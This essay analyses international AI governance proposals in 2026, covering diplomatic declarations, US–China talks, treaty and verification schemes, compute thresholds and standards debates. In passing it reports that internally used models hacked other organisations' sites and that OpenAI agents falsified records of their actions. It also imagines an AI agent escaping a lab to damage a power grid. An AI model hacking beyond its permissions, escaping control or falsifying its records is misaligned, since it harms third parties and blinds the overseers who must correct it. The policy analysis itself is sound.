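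China and Russia backed the principles, which made this a diplomatic success for the United States. The text was also easy to accept because it is not binding and no government has to change a law. The ministers' accompanying statement supports open and transparent standards development without naming any standard. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, backed the push for innovation but warned of attacks by rogue models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

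Nineteen days later, Finland and Norway launched an appeal that took the opposite approach. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks three groups to act.

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
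3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium and compare it with a state's records, but the call does not specify a capability threshold or who would measure it. Legislators who needed a numerical threshold have so far used training compute instead.

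The 22 signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Without the United States and China, the call covers few of the companies that its signers want to test.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcement would probably be faster, but it would do little about a developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States. Governments can also enforce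 their own laws while they negotiate.

The third text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detail on their commitments. Developers promised to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

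The signers also promised a common framework for evaluating models, based partly on the work of the international network of government AI institutes. Non-sensitive results will go into a public repository in a standard format. This is the most useful commitment on standards in any of the recent texts, because it is specific and the institutes already know how to work on it. A shared format would at least let readers see where the institutes' methods differ.

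The French president's office did not announce a timetable or any sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Several important participants did not sign. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that no official EU representative took part, although the EU has the most detailed AI law of anyone involved. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

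On 23 November Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast, since ISO usually takes about three years to develop a single standard.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A global framework would have little effect without the United States and China, whose leaders met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, President Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time" (Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026)). China soon confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according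 to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

The September summit in Washington produced a more definite result. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Xi told him both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet, issued after the summit, that announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

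The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new rule on renting out chips. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

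Some of these claims have much better support than others.

| Reported agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Confirmed in May and September |
| Channel for reporting incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Confirmed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent "expected" it on 10 November | General cooperation on safety risks |
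| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Trump's remarks in November | General cooperation on safety risks |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent's remarks in November | Xi urged human control of AI in general |
| Use of the name "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet, September | State media still write "artificial intelligence" |

Testing is the item most worth watching. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks but does not mention testing. An exchange may well happen,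 but for now it is only something the US government expects.

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding goes much further, so one would expect both governments to put it in writing.

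Even the incident channel was not working by mid-November. Officials were still contacting each other directly, according to Reuters interviews cited by VOA. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist in Washington, had predicted a hotline and warned that its value would depend on who staffed it.

A hotline also depends on each side being willing to use it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in State 1 and damages a power grid in State 2. Reporting the accident would do State 1 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If State 1 stays silent, State 2 may trace the agent and mistake the accident for an attack, starting a crisis that would do State 1 100 units of harm. If there is a 50 percent chance that State 2 traces the agent and a 40 percent chance that it then makes this mistake, the expected harm to State 1 from silence is 20 units, so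 it should report the accident.

If the agent never leaves the laboratory's own network, State 2 has perhaps a 5 percent chance of finding out, so State 1's expected loss from silence falls to 2 and it keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the channel could work largely without outside enforcement for accidents that cross the border. It would work much less well for domestic near misses, even though the other country could learn a great deal from them.

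### Reasons for talking and for holding back

The Trump administration avoids limits mainly because it thinks the United States is ahead. Trump said in September that the country led China by at least a year and that a leader does not "open it up". He has also argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China catch up. Bessent, by contrast, said in May that the United States could pursue talks because it was ahead, and in November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

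China presents AI safety as a shared duty of the two leading countries. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Beijing also objects to American controls on chips and models. In late August or early September, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and complained that Anthropic kept its most powerful models from China.

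Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts Beijing's sincerity. He said that in earlier talks American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls, and he expects China to use any new dialogue to gain access to chips. His first-hand account is valuable, but it comes from only one side of the talks. A government under export controls would raise them in any talks, whether or not it cared about safety. China has agreed to an incident channel without getting the controls lifted, which is some evidence against the view that it will negotiate only about chips.

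The United States and China each have some reason to doubt the other. The United States tightened its chip rules days before asking for cooperation on safety, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' leaders can still share warnings during such a dispute, but limits on training would be much harder to agree on because each side would suspect the other of using them to get ahead.

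### Overlapping memberships

The groups overlap. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation in July and signed the Finland–Norway call in September. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed that call and then joined the United States in San Francisco. Of the six governments behind the Paris Call, all but France had also signed the Finland–Norway call.

Some governments have signed texts that seem to conflict. Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey backed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulatory bodies, and less than three weeks later asked the UN to explore a new international institution. The two positions could be compatible, since an institution that checks compliance need not be a regulator. But the governments will have to choose between them if the United States opposes the institution, as it opposed the UN's panel.

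The wording of the texts on safety is converging. Finland, Norway and the signers of the Paris Call want outside evaluation of advanced models and shared reports of serious incidents, and the American and Chinese governments have accepted a version of incident reporting. The remaining disagreement is about how binding the measures should be. Finland and Norway ask for mandatory testing in their call, whereas the White House prefers voluntary testing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways.

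Governments are forming rival groups on chips and supply chains. None of the six WAICO founders that Xinhua named signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indonesia, one of the six, is also among the countries that now need an American licence for advanced chips. A common testing framework could also split, because China does not belong to the network of institutes that the Paris Call's signers want to build on.

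The division is not yet permanent. Unlike the Central German pact of 1828, the San Francisco Declaration does not stop its signers from joining another group or adopting a standard that China helped to write. The Netherlands, home to ASML, attended the launch of Pax Silica but did not sign the declaration, so it has even more freedom.

Britain may have the best chance to connect the groups in 2027, when it takes over the G20 presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to put AI at the top of the agenda and promote international standards. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways to make their AI governance initiatives reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Burnham will need the agreement of both China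 and an American government that has just persuaded the G20 to regulate lightly.

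## The dispute over what to agree first on AI, 2019 to 2026

Britain will also have to decide what to ask the G20 to agree on first. Researchers, executives and officials have proposed four starting points, and events in 2026 made the choice more urgent. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they used internally had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic then each backed a coordinated slowdown.

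| Starting point | First agreement | Who has to agree at the start | Who punishes refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Minimum rules for national regulators | Any group of willing states | Members, by limiting AI trade |
| Treaty and verification | Limits on training, with inspections | The United States and China | The treaty's parties |
| Market access | Tests before a model goes on sale | Countries with large markets | The same countries, by excluding products |
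| National rules | None | Nobody | Each state at home |

### A standards body first

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that AI did not need a new institution at first. ISO, IEC and the IEEE could write the standards, which would spread through trade law, government purchasing and large companies. Rivals that agreed on definitions and measurements would trust each other more and could move on to stricter agreements. Cihon's example is the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries worldwide adopted and enforced.

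That example only partly supports "standards first". Cihon also reports that the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals because American law already restricted the company and it wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rule. A national rule in a large market therefore helped to produce the international one.

Like Abbott and Snidal, Cihon separated standards that parties benefit from sharing from those that someone has to enforce. He expected companies to adopt the first kind for their own reasons. He thought safety rules for basic research would be the hardest to spread, because they cost money and customers don't see the result. Companies do sometimes pay to meet such standards. By 2017, ISO's environmental management standard had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 per site. But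 Cihon accepted that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he knew of no standard that governed fundamental research.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed trade limits to supply the missing enforcement. The International AI Organization they proposed would certify states, not companies.

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for advanced civilian AI.
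2. Each state writes them into law. It might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks the state's laws and whether its regulators can enforce them, and certifies the state if they pass.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.
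5. The organisation can make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that a state that does not apply them loses its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker means losing trade, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this step, a government that wants to spare a rule-breaker has to persuade the other members to change the rules. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended effects. This is encouraging, though governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

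The same step makes the organisation fragile if a large member leaves. Suppose five members have 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the world market for AI, and each stays only while the other members together have at least 45 percent. If a member with 10 percent leaves, everyone else stays. If the member with 40 percent leaves, each member with 20 percent finds that the others now have only 40 percent, so both leave too. Each of the two smallest members then has only one partner, with 10 percent, so they also leave. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that the great powers shared an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but that their interests in AI diverge more.

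They thought that governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. Three years and several summits later, it does not exist. In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, Trager (2026) proposed a lighter version that he thinks governments could build within months. He sees little hope for a binding treaty on the pace of development, because the United States and China each want to get ahead and do not trust each other. A summit declaration could create the new body, much as a G7 communiqué created FATF.

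The body's standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety tests. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people can stop the process. Officials would read each country's laws and collect data from the firms that supply computing power, without sending foreign inspectors into companies. Members would trade AI technology only with states that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from states that did not, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips.

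A company's conduct is harder to check than a law, because laws are public. In western and central Africa, ICAO's auditors found good aviation laws but weak enforcement. With AI, even the company may not know what its systems did. Trager writes that the OpenAI agents behind one of the 2026 break-ins falsified the records of their actions. He proposes combining data from computing suppliers with agreements under which leading developers share information directly. That would probably reveal a large training run, but it would reveal much less about what a finished model does inside its developer's network.

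Trager expects the United States and China to join the body, especially if their trading partners do. He assumes that both want their partners' equipment and customers more than they want to stay free of the body's rules. The United States can also pressure those partners, since it claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined but kept supplying the United States while it stayed out, the plan would fail in the country where it matters most.

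### Company proposals at the 2026 G7 summit

Heads of the leading AI companies had lunch with the G7's leaders at Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leaders not to "splinter". He proposed cooperation on access to advanced models and on trade in chips that would exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

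The executives had an obvious interest in a common standard, which would spare their companies duplicate tests. The Brookings commentary nevertheless advised the G7 to accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. It also recommended that the standards cover business conduct, such as whether companies that control computing power give other developers access to it. Companies would presumably prefer standards that covered only technical questions.

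Brookings names FATF and the Basel Committee as models of enforcement. FATF is a much better example, because the EU faced no penalty when the Basel Committee gave it a poor grade.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Other members had more reason to hesitate, because the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* suggests that such unilateral action could undermine the plan, and that France and the wider EU have pursued their own rules, which do not assume American leadership.

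The companies' plan also differs from Trager's over China. Trager expects China to join from the start or soon after. Under the order Amodei set out in September, outside evaluators would first work inside the companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and global coordination would come last (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). This order makes sense if the democracies stay far enough ahead that China later has to accept rules it did not write. It would make much less sense if Chinese models caught up and most other countries used them.

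### A treaty and verification first

Other researchers think that a shared standard does not address the main problem. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the Korean science university KAIST, describes the race as a Prisoners' Dilemma in which both countries could suffer catastrophically if AI became uncontrollable, but whichever slows down alone falls behind. Agreeing on what to call a dangerous model does not change those incentives, but a limit on development might, if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

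Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for such limits and added one of their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, a developer would have to accept audits of its models, its information security and its management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project whose risks it judged unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because development could otherwise continue.

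The proposals they reviewed set very different thresholds. The table includes plans by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The last column shows how long 758 H100 chips would need to reach each threshold at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is the number that exceeds the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

| Proposal | Threshold, FLOP | What it triggers | Time with 758 H100s |
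|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation | 55 minutes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may go further | 4 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | A national licence | 38 days |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation | 382 days |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | A ban | 954 days |

Negotiators who started from these figures would have to settle a ten-thousandfold disagreement about where regulation should begin. Some of the figures are also out of date. Meta's Llama 3.1 already exceeds the level at which Bilge would ban training.

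A treaty that lets institutes pause a project also needs a way to tell when a project is too dangerous, and existing tests are not yet good enough for this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as "safe". They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions would probably not help someone make a weapon, but that a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests looking for tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people.

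Until such tests exist, whether a model is allowed will depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. The institutes could rarely stop a model if they had to prove it was dangerous, but few advanced models would pass if developers had to prove they were safe, as Miotti and Wasil propose. Governments could disagree about this burden even if they agreed on every other article of the treaty.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making training above a set amount of computation physically difficult, instead of using tests as the trigger. Chips would carry a tamper-proof cap on the operations they perform, or would need a licence to run. A global registry would record who owned them, and states would limit how many chips companies could make and export.

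Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this system to taxation. The tax code sets the rate, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for anyone who underpaid. Developers would ignore a compute limit that nobody enforced. Without audits, enforcement would miss secret cheating, and auditors need a clear limit to check against. Tests would still be useful, because a new model that matched an older one with less computation would be a reason to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to chips, are not ready.

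The less reliably inspectors catch cheats, the larger the penalty has to be. In the earlier Prisoners' Dilemma example, a fine of just over 1 point deters cheating if every cheat is caught. If inspectors catch only a fraction *p* of cheats, the fine has to exceed 1/*p* points, which is about 1.1 points if they catch 90 percent and 4 points if they catch 25 percent.

The United States may also need to apply pressure to get a treaty in the first place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington has to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. China could respond with pressure too, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. If both sides can hurt each other, an existing treaty becomes easier to keep, but threats could also end the talks meant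 to produce one. China has less to fear from a freeze if the gap between American and Chinese models is small. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. But a small gap also makes a freeze less attractive to Washington, because American companies would give up their chance to widen it.

Critics doubt that anyone could verify such a deal. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they can a reactor. It adds that the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls.

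AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that inspectors could work on site, examine hardware and question employees, which would make a large secret training run extremely difficult. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise think governments can constrain development in ways independent auditors can check.

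This reply is fairly convincing for declared data centres, since an inspector inside the building learns far more than an official reading its electricity meter. It is less convincing for sites that a government hides, and it requires each side to let its rival's experts into its best laboratories. Trager and colleagues left the monitoring of companies mainly to the companies' own governments, partly because inspectors could learn technical secrets. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) had compared a verification regime with non-proliferation and with an international monopoly on advanced AI, and concluded it was too soon to say which was most feasible.

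Any treaty of this kind requires both governments to be able to check each other and to fear losing control of AI more than coming second. Lee sees some hope in Beijing's concern for social stability, which an AI system that hacked state institutions would threaten. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", reported by Kumari, suggests that Washington is more afraid of coming second. A trial of inspections could help show which fear is stronger in each government. If inspectors showed that they could find a hidden training run and either government still refused any limit, distrust would no longer explain the refusal.

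### Market access first

In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that "middle powers" act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. These countries, which include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, have economic weight but lack the leading AI companies. They would admit a model only after its developer had tested it and let independent auditors check the work. They would also pool laboratories and incident reports and, in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027, agree on limits that no developer may cross.

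Whether a developer would comply depends on what it loses by refusing. Suppose it earns a profit of 60 from a model over one year, and testing costs 2 and delays the release by three months. The table shows what each choice costs the developer.

| Developer's choice | Coalition provides 30 percent of profit | Coalition provides 10 percent of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and sell only elsewhere | 18 | 6 |
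| Comply, and delay the release only in the coalition | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Comply, and delay the release everywhere | 17 | 17 |

If the developer can sell the model elsewhere during the tests, it complies even with the small coalition. If the coalition requires tests before release anywhere, the developer complies only when the coalition provides more than about 28 percent of the developer's profit. These numbers are invented, and a developer that can keep selling an older model loses less from any delay. The example still shows why the version that companies would accept most easily protects people least. A model already on sale in the United States can be used to attack a hospital in Brazil three months before Brazil's auditors finish testing it.

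The plan has other gaps. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing directly from the coalition's customers, so it has little to lose, and anyone can copy the model across a border. Many of the best Chinese models are given away. A sales rule also misses models that a company uses only internally, like those in the July break-ins, unless the audits cover development too.

Many people doubt that middle powers have enough leverage. BetaKit reported that a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause, because Canada does not have the right chips. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

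Those shares measure who can train models, whereas LaForge and Orr's argument depends on who buys them. A country without chips cannot make anyone stop training, but it can refuse to let its banks and ministries use an untested model. Keeping the coalition together would be harder. Its members would have to do without the best models while they waited, and the American government or an American company could offer one member early access, much as Prussia dealt with its neighbours one at a time.

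LaForge and Orr's plan also requires the two great powers to tolerate the rule. American officials have threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls, and could make the same threat against the coalition's members. The plan would look hopeless if a leading developer withdrew from the coalition's markets and the members dropped the tests to get it back. If the developer instead returned and took the tests, other countries would have a good reason to join.

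### National rules first

The Trump administration would rather not start with an international agreement. It prefers light rules for each sector, an approach the G20's ministers endorsed in the Carolina Principles. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, cited in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". On this view, the leading country gets to set the standards, so an early agreement would only slow it down. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race that America must win at all costs.

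Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a more cautious version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for measures worth taking either way. Their proposals would help the government see how far companies have automated their own research, and would speed up work on verification so that rivals who distrust each other could make a deal later. They would also extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. But if Salib is right about Beijing, a longer lead could make China less willing to accept a freeze.

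National rules need a standard too, as the United States found in June 2026. The government had announced a voluntary testing programme and then restricted the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, who had contributed to the AI Action Plan as a White House official, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the result was a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. He thought officials would keep refusing permission until they had a specification for judging when a model was safe. The government's own standards centre could not easily supply one, because its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work. Ball agreed with the administration that the risks were serious, so his objection was to the missing standard, not to regulation itself.

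### Whether it is too early for standards

The best argument for waiting is that an early standard could lock in immature methods. There is good evidence for this, because tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark, so a government that adopted one company's thresholds today might choose badly.

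The economist Paul David described the opposite danger in the 1980s. When a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, governments can easily influence the choice only for a short time, which he called a narrow window. Suppose laboratories choose between an older test method worth 10 and a newer one worth 14, and each laboratory already using a method adds 1 to its value because shared methods make results easier to compare. Once the older method is 5 users ahead, each newcomer prefers it, by 15 to 14, and its lead keeps growing. A regulator could tip the choice before that point by persuading a few laboratories, but afterwards it would have to move many of them at once.

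David did not think this made the decision easy. He called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology when they know the least about it. Economists including Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed his most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, because they found little good evidence that the rival layout was much faster. Markets may escape bad standards more often than David suggested.

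*The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) uses the internet to argue for acting early. The US government paid for the research behind the internet's basic protocols and controlled the master list of addresses for about three decades. It gave up that control only in 2016, when the institutions around the internet had matured. But private companies, rather than the government, built today's leading AI models. Computers also have to follow the internet's protocols to connect, and nothing comparable makes AI developers follow a safety standard.

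Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose dividing standards into separate modules with version numbers, in answer to the charge that standards freeze technology. Each AI system would carry a machine-readable label that reported, for example, its bias, its energy use and the origin of its data. Laws would define what was acceptable, and the standard would specify how to show that a system complied. If a better measure of bias appeared, committees could replace the bias module without changing the others. Wasi and colleagues point to lists of software components, which spread without a treaty because the US government required them from its suppliers.

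Revising a standard helps only if the benefit exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose 40 laboratories use a test when a better one appears, and the better one is worth an extra 4 to each of the 100 laboratories that will eventually need it. The total benefit is 400, so switching is worthwhile if it costs each of the 40 less than 10. Replacing a set of prompts or a file format could easily meet that condition, but replacing a law, or an agency whose staff and procedures depend on the old test, often would not. Governments could therefore agree on vocabulary, formats and reporting methods now with little risk, but would have more reason to wait before fixing a passing score. Labels of this kind would still do little about a model that escapes its developer's control, which none of the three example measures would detect.

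The case for waiting also assumes that, whatever China does in the meantime, the United States will still be able to shape the rules when the methods are ready. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, think this assumption is mistaken. They warn that cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards even while the United States leads at the frontier, and that American companies would then face higher costs abroad. China's organisation in Shanghai has not yet published a technical standard. If it does, and Indonesia or Pakistan makes American developers follow it, the United States will have waited too long.
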